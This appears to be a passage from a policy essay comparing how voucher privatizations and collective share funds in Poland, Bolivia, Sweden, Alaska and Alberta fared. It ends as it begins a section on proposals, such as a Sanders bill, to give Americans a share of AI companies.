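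A voucher holder who kept their shares could own part of a profitable company and still receive very little from it. Bena and Hanousek's *Rent Extraction by Large Shareholders* compared dividend policies across Czech firms and found that those with a majority owner aimed to pay out a small part of their profits. It concluded from the size of the difference between these firms and others that controlling shareholders were enriching themselves at the expense of smaller ones.

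### Poland's National Investment Funds

Poland had its plan ready in 1993 but did not start until 1995, according to *Porównanie procesów przekształceń własnościowych* (1998), a comparison of the Polish and Czech programs. The government created fifteen National Investment Funds and gave them shares in 512 state companies. About 27 million adults were each entitled to buy one certificate for 20 złoty, then about $8, and exchange it for one share in every fund. They did not have to choose between companies or funds, so the funds had no need to win them over with advertised promises, as Kožený had done.

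Svejnar had suggested something similar for Czechoslovakia. Kyn objected that officials would have to run such a scheme from the center and that it would hardly interest people in investing. Nearly 26 million Poles bought a certificate in Poland's scheme, but the certificates cost 20 złoty and soon sold for several times as much, which would have attracted people with no interest in owning shares.

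The government divided each company in the same way:

| Owner | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| Lead fund | 33% |
| Other fourteen funds | 27% in total, about 1.9% each |
| Employees, free of charge | 15% |
| State treasury | 25% |

Each Polish fund was the lead owner of about 34 companies. Because it held a third of each company's shares, it had more power over managers than a Czech fund, which was limited to 20%, and it gained more if the company improved.

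Most of the funds hired professional managers, usually groups of Polish and foreign banks and consulting firms. Managers received a fixed yearly fee and could also earn 1% of the fund's shares for each year they served, plus 5% at the end of their contract, for a total of 15% over ten years. The shares gave them a reason to raise the fund's value, but the fixed fee was due even if the value fell. Both payments came out of the public's stake. If managers earned the full 15%, certificate holders would own 85% of the funds. Since the funds held 60% of each company, certificate holders would indirectly own 51% of each company.

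The certificates began trading on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in 1996 and peaked at more than 100 złoty, over five times the original price, but later lost much of that value. Many people had already sold theirs for cash, some to street dealers. Remaining holders had to exchange their certificates for fund shares by the end of 1998 and could sell those just as freely.

By May 1999 the magazine Polityka had concluded that the funds had not met most of the hopes placed in them. Its *fundusze inwestycyjne* said the program was supposed to teach people to invest and give companies easier access to credit and new technology. Over the next decade, banks and other large investors took control of the funds as small holders sold. These investors sold off most of the companies, merged some funds and turned others into ordinary businesses. Parliament repealed the law behind the program, effective 2013.

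### Who gained from slower pooling

Poland's design gave people a fairer start. Everyone who took part received the same diversified stake, and a securities commission had been supervising the market since 1991, seven years before the Czech Republic had one. Nothing on the scale of the Harvard case happened in Poland. That may be partly because Poland's program was smaller. It distributed shares in 512 companies, while the Czech Republic, with about a quarter of the population, distributed shares in more than 1,600.

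Supervision did much less to keep ownership broad, because it did not change people's reasons for selling. A Pole who sold a certificate for 100 złoty made about $30, while one who kept it had fifteen small shareholdings to follow and almost no influence over any of them. The government had spent two years designing the funds so that each company would have a strong owner, but it did not require citizens to hold their shares for a minimum period. Buyers who accumulated those shares could take over the funds and, with them, the lead stakes in dozens of companies at a time.

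## How new governments ended collective share funds in Bolivia and Sweden

Collective funds held shares on behalf of Bolivians and Swedes, who therefore could not sell them as most Czechs and Poles had sold their stakes in privatized companies. Newly elected governments ended the funds in both countries. In 2006 Bolivia's government took the fund's energy shares for the state but kept paying the old-age benefit that the fund had financed. Sweden's government abolished five union-run funds after the 1991 election. Those funds had never made payments to citizens.

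### Half for investors, most of the rest for citizens

Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, Bolivia's president from 1993 to 1997, called his form of privatization "capitalization". An investor paid the company for new shares rather than buying existing ones from the government, so the treasury received nothing. The new shares made up half the total and came with control of management. For example, an investor would put $100 million into a company worth $100 million and own half of the resulting $200 million company.

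Most of the other half went into a collective fund for all resident Bolivians who were at least 21 at the end of 1995. The companies' workers held a small part. Two private pension managers ran the fund, which owned large minority stakes in the former state oil and gas, telecommunications, electricity and railway companies and in the national airline.

A 1996 law required the fund to pay these citizens a yearly benefit, the Bonosol, for life from age 65. Their heirs would receive nothing, and younger Bolivians had no claim. Officials planned to start selling the fund's shares in about 2035 and to use up the last of the money when the last recipient died, which they expected to happen in 2056.

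### A first payment on borrowed money

The government set the 1997 Bonosol at $248. Valdez Montoya, writing at the time, described the government as determined to pay at least part of the money before that year's election. *Evaluación de la sostenibilidad del pago del Bonosol* (Gamboa Rivera, 2006) compares the official forecasts with what happened. The planned cost in the table is the forecast number of recipients multiplied by $248.

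| | Plan | Outcome in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $1,675 million | $1,520 million |
| Yearly return in dollars | About 10% | Less than 5% |
| Recipients | 295,000 | More than 364,000 |
| Cost of the benefit | $73 million | $94 million |

The fund received only $45 million in company dividends, so it would have fallen $28 million short even with the expected number of recipients. Some of the extra claimants had lied about their age or lived abroad, and the population forecast was also wrong. The pension managers borrowed $48 million from banks at more than 11% interest, using the fund's shares as security. When Gamboa Rivera put the actual figures into the government's model, the model showed the fund running out in 2015, about four decades early.

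At a 1997 discussion recorded by the Wilson Center, an American research institute, critics noted that the government must have assumed the companies would pay dividends almost at once. They discussed the alternative of selling 51% of each company and giving the rest directly to pension funds.

Hugo Banzer's government took office in August 1997. Late that year, the pension regulator told the fund's managers to pay the next Bonosol with money from workers' insurance premiums. The managers refused in January 1998. They needed more than $155 million for benefits and debts but expected only $35 million in dividends. Sánchez de Lozada's party, by then in opposition, argued that the fund could sell shares. The government suspended the payment instead.

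### The Bolivida and the return of the Bonosol

In June 1998 a new law divided Bolivia's fund. It assigned 30% to people who had been over 50 at the end of 1995, to provide them with a smaller benefit, the Bolivida, from age 65. The other 70% was for younger adults, who would receive "popular shares" that they could sell, bequeath or use as collateral. The government said this would return the property to its owners.

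No one received a popular share. The state had no reliable register of who was entitled to one, and it could not set a price because the companies had not listed even 5% of their shares on the stock exchange. Bolivida payments began in December 2000, at $60 for each year since 1998. They required no loans or share sales but used all of the fund's dividends, including those from the 70% reserved for younger people.

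Sánchez de Lozada returned to power in 2002 after promising to restore the Bonosol. That November, a law set it at 1,800 bolivianos ($242) a year from 2003 to 2007. The companies were still earning only about 3% a year on the value set when investors bought in. The law therefore transferred shares from the collective fund to workers' individual pension accounts at that value, about a third above the companies' book value, and drew cash from those accounts when dividends fell short.

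Those accounts had been earning more than 8% a year. Gamboa Rivera estimates that earning one percentage point less each year over a working life of about 25 years cuts a worker's pension by 15%. Unlike most Hungarians after 2010, Bolivian workers still had their accounts, but they were now subsidizing a benefit for people who were already old.

In January 2006 Gamboa Rivera calculated that the fund could afford to pay only about Bs700 ($87) a year to everyone entitled. The Bolivida had been lower than that, but the restored Bonosol, at Bs1,800, was more than twice as high. At that rate the fund would run out in 2019 or 2022, depending on the value given to its shares, and at least half of the 3.1 million people entitled would be left without the benefit. The companies would have had to earn at least 9% a year after inflation for the fund to pay everyone Bs1,800, and they had made 5.7% in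 their best year. Gamboa Rivera concluded that governments had set the Bonosol to keep election promises, not to match what the fund could afford.

### The payment outlives the shares

Evo Morales won the presidency in December 2005 after promising to nationalize gas. On May 1, 2006, he decreed that the fund's shares in three oil and gas companies would pass to the state oil company, YPFB, without compensation. The decree also promised that the state would replace the lost dividends so that the Bonosol could continue. Older people therefore kept their payments. Adults too young to collect the benefit lost the most, but they had never received a share or payment to defend.

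In February 2008 the government replaced the Bonosol with the Renta Dignidad ("dignity pension"), a monthly payment that starts at 60 instead of 65. Older residents qualify whether or not they were adults in 1995, which made eligibility broader. Its main source of funding is a tax on oil and gas. By the end of 2015 the state had paid 1.1 million people a total of Bs16.3 billion. The government had kept its promise to older people, but their payments now depended on tax revenue instead of a fund of shares.

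That revenue proved unreliable, first because oil prices fell and later because Bolivia produced less gas. In 2025 the Renta Dignidad was Bs350 a month for people without another pension, and oil and gas taxes were still its main legal source of funding. Rodrigo Paz became president that November, ending the long rule of Morales's party, and kept the basic amount unchanged in 2026. A decree, reproduced by Brújula Digital, gave recipients without another pension an extra Bs150 a month for a year. El Día's *Adultos mayores recibirán hasta Bs 1.100 en diciembre por la Renta Dignidad* (2026) reports that a year-end bonus and a second temporary program raise the maximum December payment to Bs1,100, or about $91.

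The government is paying for much of this with debt. In September 2026 Paz signed a law approving up to $500 million in credit from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), including $485 million for the Renta Dignidad, according to eju.tv's *Rige Ley que garantiza $us 500 millones para fortalecer la protección social* (2026). Of the total, $290 million is new lending, and the rest comes from unused health and pandemic loans. One aim listed on the IDB's project page, *Program for Strengthening of the Social Protection System in Bolivia I* (2026), is to keep paying the Renta Dignidad during the country's economic adjustment.

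Hoy Bolivia's *El Gobierno endeuda al país para pagar ocho meses de Renta Dignidad* (2026) estimates that the loan will cover about eight months of payments and presents it as a sign that the treasury lacks cash. At December's exchange rate, the loan would last about 14 months if the government paid Bs350 to 1.2 million people, or 10 months if it paid them all Bs500. Bolivia also borrowed to pay its elderly in 1997.

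Cutting the payment would be very hard on its recipients. An official of the Catholic charity Cáritas said that 82% of Bolivia's 1.2 million older people survive on it (Erbol, *El 82% de los adultos mayores en el país sobrevive con la*, 2026).

### Meidner's plan to issue new shares

Sweden's share funds grew out of its unions' wage policy. From the 1950s, unions and employers negotiated wages nationally, and weak and strong companies gave the same increases. An increase that a struggling textile mill could barely afford left a successful exporter with extra profit. The unions accepted this to narrow pay differences, but they did not want their wage restraint to enrich shareholders. In practice, exporters short of workers often paid more than the agreed wage, which reduced the extra profit.

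Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, proposed a remedy in 1975 with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond, and the confederation's congress endorsed it in 1976. Each year, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares worth 10% to 20% of their profits to funds run by the unions. The companies would pay no cash, and existing owners would keep their shares but own a shrinking part of the company. The Sanders bill for American AI companies would also take shares instead of money. In *The Meidner Plan for Socialism*, Bruenig (2016) sympathetically explains how the Swedish plan would have worked alongside the wage policy.

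Suppose a company worth 100 earns 10 a year and issues the funds shares worth 20% of that profit, or 2. If it pays out the other 8, it is worth 102 at the end of the year. The funds then own 2/102, or about 2%, and the original owners own 100/102. After *n* years, the original owners' share is (100/102)ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 35 years. The table shows how long the funds would take to own half of a company at different rates of profit, assuming they receive shares only through the levy.

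| Yearly profit as a share of the company's value | Years to half ownership at a 10% levy | Years to half ownership at a 20% levy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 139 | 70 |
| 10% | 70 | 35 |
| 20% | 35 | 18 |

The most profitable companies would have passed to the unions first. Meidner stated this aim openly in a union magazine in 1975: "We want to deprive the old capital owners of their power" (quoted in Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). Individual workers would have received no shares or payments from the funds, because paying workers at profitable companies would have undone the policy of equal pay.

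### The diluted law of 1983

Leaders of the Social Democratic Party, the unions' political ally, had doubts from the start. Olof Palme, the party leader, was reluctant to fight the 1979 election on the plan, and Kjell-Olof Feldt, the party's main economist, thought it too radical. In 1981 Feldt's group and the unions agreed on a version in which the funds would buy shares on the stock market. This changed the plan fundamentally, because existing owners would now be paid for any shares they gave up. When that year's party congress approved this version, delegates nevertheless stood and sang the "Internationale".

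The Social Democrats returned to power in 1982 and passed a law at the end of 1983.

| | Meidner's plan, 1976 | Law of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| How the funds got shares | Companies issued new ones | The funds bought them at market prices |
| Source of money | 10% to 20% of profits, paid in shares | A 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor (SEK) and a payroll levy of 0.2% |
| Limit on ownership | None, so the funds would eventually control large companies | 8% of the votes in a listed company for each fund |
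| Limit on time | None | New money only until 1990 |
| Control | Unions | Five regional boards, each with seven union members out of nine |
| Payment to individuals | None | None |

Companies could deduct the profits tax from their ordinary corporate tax. Each fund could receive up to SEK 400 million a year and had to pay the public pension system a 3% real return. A fund could transfer half of its votes in a company to the local union. The five funds could have pooled up to 40% of the votes in one company, but they never tried to take control this way.

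### The march and the years that followed

The Swedish Employers' Confederation had campaigned against the funds since 1978. On October 4, 1983, the day parliament opened, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. The organizers held protests on the same date every year until 1991, though they struggled to match the first.

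The employers' campaign probably changed public opinion. Between September 1981 and August 1982, opposition to the proposal rose from 38% to 57%, and support fell from 27% to 15%. But voters ranked the funds only sixth among the issues in the 1982 election and sixteenth in 1985, and the Social Democrats won both elections. The share of entrepreneurs who called the funds the biggest threat to them fell from 72% in 1983 to 14% by 1988.

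The funds remained small. At the end of 1991 they together had assets of SEK 20.1 billion and owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock exchange, which made them its eighth-largest owner. They had little influence over companies. When one fund wanted to nominate an outside candidate to the board of the clothing company H&M in 1990, the majority owner refused. Meidner himself concluded that the funds did not differ much from ordinary investment companies.

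Researchers disagree about how well the funds invested, mostly because of timing. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds generally met the financial goals in the law but gave workers little influence over companies. Westerberg found that they fell SEK 2.3 billion short of the goal of passing on a 3% real return. Pontusson and Kuruvilla's figures stop in 1989, when the funds were SEK 7.7 billion ahead of that goal, and share prices fell sharply over the next two years. Two state agencies compared the funds with share indexes and found that they had done 1.5% and 5% worse, a modest gap for funds that could buy only Swedish shares.

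### How the new government scattered the money

A center-right coalition won Sweden's 1991 election. On October 4, eight years to the day after the first march, Prime Minister Carl Bildt told parliament that his government would phase out the funds. The government did so in its first bill, in which it argued that a healthy economy depended on private ownership and that the funds had been an attempt to socialize part of Swedish business.

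The government moved the assets into a temporary fund and aimed to sell them by July 1994, before the next election. The state auditors estimated that restructuring the portfolio so quickly cost SEK 3 billion. But share prices rose strongly after Sweden let its currency float in 1992, so the temporary fund could give away more than the SEK 20 billion it had received.

- About SEK 6.5 billion went to two new venture capital companies, Atle and Bure. The businesses that had paid most of the profits tax received large stakes in them, and about 16,000 smaller businesses received shares in regional investment funds.
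- Research foundations received about SEK 10 billion in early 1994 and shared another SEK 8 billion with other new foundations later that year.
- Two state universities received SEK 1.7 billion to become private foundations.

Bure later became a large investor in private hospitals and publicly funded private schools, so money collected for union-run funds helped private companies enter the Swedish welfare state. The businesses that had paid the tax got some of it back, and the public could benefit from the research. Employees received nothing directly, although their payroll contributions had also financed the funds.

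Bildt's government spread the money so widely partly to stop the Social Democrats from restoring the funds. A later parliament could have repealed the abolition law, but it would have had to find new money or take the old money back from universities, foundations and thousands of companies. The Social Democrats returned to office in 1994 but did not restore the funds. In 1996 they used the remaining SEK 370 million, along with SEK 10 billion from other public pension funds, to start a pension fund that invested in small and unlisted companies.

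### Why the shares had so few defenders

Neither fund gave the public much reason to defend the shares themselves. In Sweden, households could not see the benefit, which was a transfer to the pension system. A cash dividend would have attracted few of the defenders that Jay Hammond hoped Alaska's dividend would create, because 3% of SEK 20.1 billion was only about SEK 70 a year for each of Sweden's 8.6 million people.

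Bolivians received a substantial payment, and every government since 2002 has kept some form of it. But the amount never depended closely on how the companies performed. When dividends fell short, the government covered the gap with bank loans and then with money from workers' pension accounts. Pensioners had no reason to care who owned the oil companies if they would receive Bs1,800 regardless. Once Morales promised to replace the dividends, he could take the shares without reducing payments to current recipients.

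The lack of a visible benefit made the funds politically easy to end, but it doesn't explain why the new governments wanted to end them. Swedish opposition rose sharply in 1981 and 1982, before the funds owned a single share. Many Swedes saw the funds as a way for the unions to gain power, which had been Meidner's aim, and the seven union seats on each board sustained that suspicion even after the law had removed most of that power. Sweden's fourth and fifth public pension funds also bought shares, but they outlasted Bildt's government, which evidently objected more to union control of shares than to public ownership of them.

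In Bolivia, too, the main changes followed changes of government. Banzer's government replaced the Bonosol in 1998, Sánchez de Lozada's restored it in 2002, and Morales's took the energy shares in 2006. Many Bolivians associated the fund with Sánchez de Lozada and with foreign control of the gas industry. But the payment has survived being one party's project. Morales's party created the Renta Dignidad, and Paz, who defeated that party, is borrowing hundreds of millions of dollars to keep paying it.

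The Meidner plan still has defenders on the left. Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) calls it a blueprint for today and blames "terrified elites" for dismantling it. That fairly describes the business campaign against the plan, but the Social Democrats had already dropped the compulsory share issues in 1981, two years before the large 1983 protest march.

Ikebe's (2022) dissertation on the politics of the funds, *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, covers the years when the party diluted the plan. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* argues that the plan failed mainly because the unions behind it were so centralized, and that business opposition mattered less than people think. The design of the funds is consistent with this, since both the plan and the law gave control to union representatives, and ordinary employees received neither shares nor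 payments. But the polls moved against the proposal while employers were campaigning hard, so it is difficult to treat their opposition as a minor cause.

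## Which design features went with survival

The table compares twelve arrangements by their design and by how much of the assets, the public benefit and the broad ownership lasted.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Can the claim be sold? | Legal rank of the protection | Spending rule | Visible personal payment | Where the money is invested | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | State | No | Constitution for the principal, statute for the rest | 5% of average value | Yearly dividend | Mostly outside Alaska | Assets and breadth, with a smaller dividend |
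| Norway | State | No | Statute on transfers, guideline on the amount | 3% over time | None | Abroad | Assets, benefit and breadth |
| Singapore, CPF | Member | No | Statute, with constitutional protection for state reserves | Members must leave in a set sum | Monthly, from 65 | Government bonds, backed by foreign assets | Assets and benefit, for people who earned wages |
| Singapore Telecom shares | Member | Yes, but the cash stayed locked until 2026 | CPF rules | None | Company dividends | One local company | Assets and benefit, for a shrinking group |
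| Chile | Member | No | Statute | Locked until retirement | Pension | Home and abroad | Part of the assets, with millions of accounts emptied |
| Peru | Member | No | Constitution and statute | Locked until retirement | Pension | Home and abroad | Part of the assets, with over a fifth of accounts at zero |
| Hungary | Member | No | Statute | Locked until retirement | Pension | Home and abroad | A promise of a state pension |
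| Russia | Citizen | Yes | Ordinary law | None | None | Russian companies | Companies, mostly with few owners |
| Czech Republic | Citizen, often through a fund | Shares, but not vouchers | Ordinary law | None | None | Czech companies | Companies, under concentrated ownership |
| Poland | Citizen, through fifteen funds | Yes | Ordinary law | None | None | Polish companies | Companies, under concentrated ownership |
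| Bolivia | Collective fund | No | Statute | Fixed benefit | Yearly, from 65 | Bolivian companies | The benefit, paid from taxes and loans |
| Sweden | Five public funds | No | Statute | 3% real return to the pension system | None | Swedish shares | Money, in the hands of foundations and businesses |

### Claims that people could sell

Ownership stayed broad in collective funds for as long as the funds existed, partly by definition, because residents had no individual shares to sell. A collective fund stops being broadly owned all at once, when a government closes it or takes its assets. Ownership through vouchers and shares narrowed through millions of separate sales, mostly by people who valued a few days' pay more than a tiny stake in a company they could not influence.

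Singapore Telecom offers the clearest test of barring shareholders from taking sale proceeds in cash, because the company and its shareholders stayed the same when that rule changed. Under the bar, the number of holders fell by roughly 2.5% a year. Once holders could take cash, a third of them sold within months. The Czech ban on selling vouchers did much less to keep ownership broad because it did not cover the shares that people received in exchange for them.

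Savers who cannot sell their personal accounts may instead press the legislature to allow withdrawals, as Chileans and Peruvians did with their pensions. The poorest savers then lost the largest share of their holdings, as they had in the voucher programs. In a collective fund, a poor resident's claim cannot run out before a rich resident's.

### Legal rank and spending rules

Legal rank explains which part of a fund was changed better than it explains whether the fund survived. Politicians under pressure changed the parts that the rules did not protect. Alaska's constitution protected the principal but not the dividend, and when money ran short the legislature cut the dividend. Singapore's government left members' balances alone but changed when they could withdraw them. Hungary's government let members keep their accounts but told them they would earn no further state pension if they did.

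Constitutional status did not always protect a fund. Peru's constitution called social security funds "intangible", but Congress opened the accounts to withdrawals. In Chile, legislators amended the constitution to allow withdrawals because the president would not propose an ordinary law. Alaska's clause may have worked better partly because it is specific. It allows the principal to be used only for income-producing investments, which leaves courts little to interpret. Norway's spending guideline has held with almost no legal force, although the fund's growth has made it easy to follow.

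The timing of a fund's rules may matter as much as their legal rank. Alaskans amended their constitution months before oil began to flow through the pipeline, when few people yet depended on the revenue. Kaznacheev (2026) sees a similar chance for newer resource producers such as Guyana and Argentina to design their institutions before large revenues arrive.

The form of the spending rule also mattered. If a fund that pays out 5% loses 30% of its value, a percentage rule eventually cuts the payment by 30%, while a fixed payment would take 7.1% of what was left. Bolivia promised a fixed amount, and in 1997 the benefit cost about 6% of the fund's value while company dividends brought in 3%. Singapore also promises fixed minimum interest rates, but its government has large reserves to cover a bad year.

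### Dividends and the case of Alberta

Jay Hammond believed that residents who received a dividend would defend the fund that paid it. The Canadian province of Alberta is a useful test of this belief because it has oil wealth like Alaska's and created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the year Alaskans voted for theirs, but pays no regular dividend.

Alberta's heritage fund started with C$1.5 billion and received 30% of the province's nonrenewable resource revenue, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*. The province halved that share in 1983 and stopped the deposits in April 1987, when it had a large budget deficit. Deposits resumed almost two decades later but lasted only two years, according to the Fraser Institute's *heritage savings and trust fund*.

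The province also spent the fund's earnings. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Alberta squandered the Heritage Fund* reports that the province put the income into its budget from 1983, and that from the mid-1980s yearly withdrawals often exceeded earnings. The fund held C$12.7 billion in 1987 and C$14.2 billion in 2011, according to BOE Report's *Report chastises Alberta for not pumping resource money into savings fund* (2013). Canadian consumer prices rose by about three-quarters over those years, so the fund lost more than a third of its purchasing power.

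| | Alaska | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Required deposits | At least 25% of mineral royalties, under the constitution | 30% of resource revenue, then 15%, then none from April 1987 |
| Main uses of earnings before 2016 | Dividends and transfers to the principal | The provincial budget |
| Regular dividend | Since 1982 | None |
| Value in 2026 | US$91.9 billion | More than C$36 billion, forecast for the fiscal year |
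| Value per resident | About US$120,000 | About C$7,000 |

The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Alberta dividend key to growing the Heritage Fund* that the dividend was crucial to Alaska's success and that Alberta should introduce one. *Funds from non-renewable energy resources* (Baena, Sévi and Warrack, 2012) also compares the Alaska and Alberta funds and recommends a public dividend as a way to bypass corrupt institutions.

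The end of Alberta's deposits in 1987 is weaker evidence for Hammond's argument than it seems, because a legal difference between Alberta's fund and Alaska's could explain the outcome by itself. Alberta's fund was based on an ordinary act. Alaska's constitution required deposits whether or not anyone received a dividend, so its legislature could not have stopped them in the same way.

The two governments' use of the earnings is more informative, because neither had to save them. Alaska's legislature moved billions of dollars into the principal, while Alberta's government put its fund's income into the budget. Alaskans had a reason to care what happened to the earnings, which determined their dividend, whereas Albertans saw no payment shrink when their government spent the income. But Alberta's oil money also had to cover more than four times as many people, so the comparison cannot show how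 much of the difference was due to the dividend.

Alberta is now trying to rebuild the fund without one. In October 2026 the government said it would retain all of the fund's income and add "strategic contributions", aiming for C$35 billion in 2027 and C$250 billion by 2050 (Government of Alberta, *Alberta delivers another budget surplus!*, 2026). The fund held more than C$32 billion at the end of the 2025–26 fiscal year. By late November the province expected it to pass C$36 billion during 2026–27, more than double its value in 2020 (Government of Alberta, *Q2 update*, 2026). To grow from there to C$250 billion by 2050 without new deposits, the fund would have to earn between 8% and 9% a year and keep all of it.

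The province has not yet had to keep this promise in a deficit year. In February 2026 it projected a C$9.4 billion deficit, but higher oil prices had turned that projection into a surplus by August, according to the Government of Alberta's *Q1 update* (2026). It had also closed each of the previous five years in surplus. There is reason to doubt that the province will keep the promise, because its approach to resource revenue changed numerous times after 1976, according to the Government of Alberta's own *Backgrounder A* (2012). If Alberta goes on saving the income through several years of deficits, Hammond's argument will look weaker.

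Other countries show that a dividend is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fund to last. Norway's fund and Singapore's reserves pay residents nothing directly and have kept their assets. Bolivia paid its pensioners a substantial benefit and still lost the shares behind it, because the payments did not depend on those shares. The link between payment and fund has weakened in Alaska too. The legislature now chooses the amount each year, so Alaskans have more reason to lobby legislators and less reason to worry about how the fund is doing.

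### Foreign assets and small shareholders

The large pools that kept their assets, in Norway, Alaska and Singapore, invest mainly outside their own territory. This keeps the money away from local projects. It also removes a motive for taking over the fund, because a portfolio of small foreign holdings gives a government cash but no power over industry at home. Morales wanted control of Bolivia's gas companies, and Sweden's new government wanted to end union influence over Swedish business. A fund that owned American and Japanese shares would not have given either of them the same reason to act.

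Foreign investment protects a fund much less against a government that needs cash, as Hungary's did. It also exposes the fund to pressure from the countries where it invests, which Norway has begun to experience. The pattern in the table may have little to do with where the funds invest. Oil exporters earn foreign currency that they can save abroad, whereas a privatization program has only domestic companies to give away.

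Small shareholders also need courts and regulators that can stop the people running a company from taking the profits. Russians had almost no such protection, and their shares sold for very little. Poland supervised its market from the start, but small shareholders there sold too. Legal protection seems to have affected what the shares were worth more than how long people kept them.

Collective funds depend on the same protection when they own part of a company that someone else controls. Norway's fund relies on the laws of the countries where it invests. Bolivia's fund held large minority stakes in companies managed by private investors and could not make those companies pay the dividends the government had counted on.

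### What a dozen cases cannot separate

Twelve arrangements are too few to isolate the effect of each feature. Even with only two possible entries in each of the table's six design columns, there would be 64 combinations, most of which have never occurred.

The effects of design are also hard to separate from the conditions in each country. Russia, the Czech Republic and Poland distributed vouchers while they were leaving communism, with new markets, untested courts and, in Russia, very high inflation. Alaska and Norway set up their funds in rich, established democracies with large oil revenues. A Norwegian-style fund might have failed in the Russia of 1992, and vouchers might have left ownership more widely spread in Norway. Countries with cautious politicians may also be more likely to write cautious rules, so some of the survival attributed to the rules may be due to the politicians' caution.

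The choice of cases adds another bias. Alaska's and Norway's funds are well known because they lasted, and the Russian program because it went badly. *Treasure Troves* (Ahmadov, Althuis and colleagues, 2025) has data on 145 sovereign wealth funds, or state-owned investment funds, in 79 countries. Many of these funds share features with the famous ones but rarely appear in debates about public ownership.

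Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. The principal and the dividend of Alaska's fund faced the same legislature and the same fall in oil prices, but the law protected them differently. Sweden's union-run funds and its fourth and fifth public pension funds all bought Swedish shares, and the government elected in 1991 abolished only the union-run ones. These contrasts are stronger evidence than any comparison between Norway and Russia, although each comes from a single place.

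### Evidence from larger samples

Cross-country studies cover many more funds, but most measure budget discipline or disclosure instead of survival. They also leave out vouchers and personal accounts.

In *Do Fiscal Rules Foster Fiscal Discipline in Resource-Rich Countries?*, a 2023 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Apeti, Basdevant and Salins studied 57 commodity exporters from 1976 to 2021. Countries with a numerical limit on spending, revenue, deficits or debt had stronger budgets, excluding resource income. Among oil exporters, such rules also weakened the tendency to spend more after export prices rose. The paper extended the approach of an earlier study by Bova and colleagues, which had found no significant effect on that tendency.

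Apeti and colleagues lacked the data to test whether governments obeyed their rules, so they looked more closely at Botswana, Mongolia and Timor-Leste. Rules brought some discipline there even when governments did not fully comply, but frequent revisions weakened the rules. This fits Norway, which exceeded its guideline several times and returned to it, and Alberta, which kept changing its policy. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, another IMF paper (Alonso-Albarran, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), found that stronger rules went with greater discipline but that many governments broke their deficit and debt limits for long periods.

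Stabilization funds, which save money when commodity prices are high and release it when prices fall, seem to make government spending steadier. Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez (2023), in *Do Sovereign Wealth Funds Reduce Fiscal Policy Pro-cyclicality?*, used data on 182 countries from 1980 to 2019. Because countries choose whether to create a fund, the study matched countries that had one with countries that didn't but looked equally likely to. Government consumption was about 14% less volatile in the countries with a fund. The study's other method implies a reduction of about 46%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, although earlier studies had disagreed about the direction too.

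This finding has limited bearing on durability, because a stabilization fund can succeed in steadying spending and still end up empty. A large savings fund can also fail to steady spending. Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud found that Norway's fiscal policy followed the commodity cycle despite the country's fiscal rule. The Economic Research Forum (2018) advises countries in the Middle East and North Africa to apply such a rule more flexibly.

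Openness is easier to measure than discipline. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency and Accountability Explored* (Truman 2017) reports 2015 scores for 60 funds, using a scoreboard developed at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The scoreboard's 33 items include whether a fund publishes audits and explains how the government may use its earnings. The average score was 62%. Norway's fund came first with 98%, while Singapore's GIC got 61%.

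The scores do not track durability closely. Alberta's fund scored 91% and Alaska's 88%, although Alberta's had stagnated for decades. GIC disclosed much less than either and kept growing. Truman dropped the Venezuelan and Kazakh funds from the list because they seemed to be emptying fast and published little, which suggests that secrecy and depletion sometimes go together. But the scoreboard measures what funds disclose, and Truman did not assess how far anyone held the funds to account in practice. Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard Best practices among SOIs* (2025), which uses different criteria, found that some funds had become more domestic and opaque.

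*The Demise of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, by Di Bonaventura Altuve, is the study that comes closest to addressing survival. It covers almost 40 countries and counts a fund as exhausted if it lost more than half its assets, failed to regain at least a fifth of what it had lost, and stayed depleted. It scores each country from 0 to 1 for exhaustion, political instability and economic crisis. Instability includes mass protests, coups and clashes between branches of government.

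If instability is necessary for exhaustion, a country's instability score should be at least as high as its exhaustion score. This held in 92% of the cases where a fund had run down to some degree, allowing for an error of one step on a seven-step scale. Instability failed the test without that allowance, and economic crisis failed with or without it. Angola went through six recessions in its fund's first years without exhausting it, while Nigeria and Mongolia ran theirs down in better times. The scores involve a good deal of judgment, and the people who assigned them may have been influenced by knowing which funds had emptied.

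Di Bonaventura Altuve argues that insecure leaders spend a fund because they do not expect to be in office when saving pays off. This fits the records of Norway and Singapore, and it suggests that a country's politics may matter more than the details of a fund's rules. But it does not explain what happened in Sweden and Hungary, where the governments were secure enough to do what they wanted. Sweden was a settled democracy when its new government abolished the union-run funds, and Fidesz had just won two-thirds of the seats in parliament when it took over the pension accounts.

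## Proposals to share the returns from AI, tested against the cases

By December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the proposals to give Americans a share of AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had set aside 5% of its shares for public benefit, but held them in a subsidiary it owns. The proposals differ greatly in size. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half of every large American AI company and could pay each American about $1,030 a year if the companies produced the cash. 5% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic could pay each American about $13.

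### How the Sanders bill would take the shares

Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, the chips and other equipment used in them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The tax would reach well beyond chatbot developers, which helps explain how his office arrived at a $7 trillion fund.

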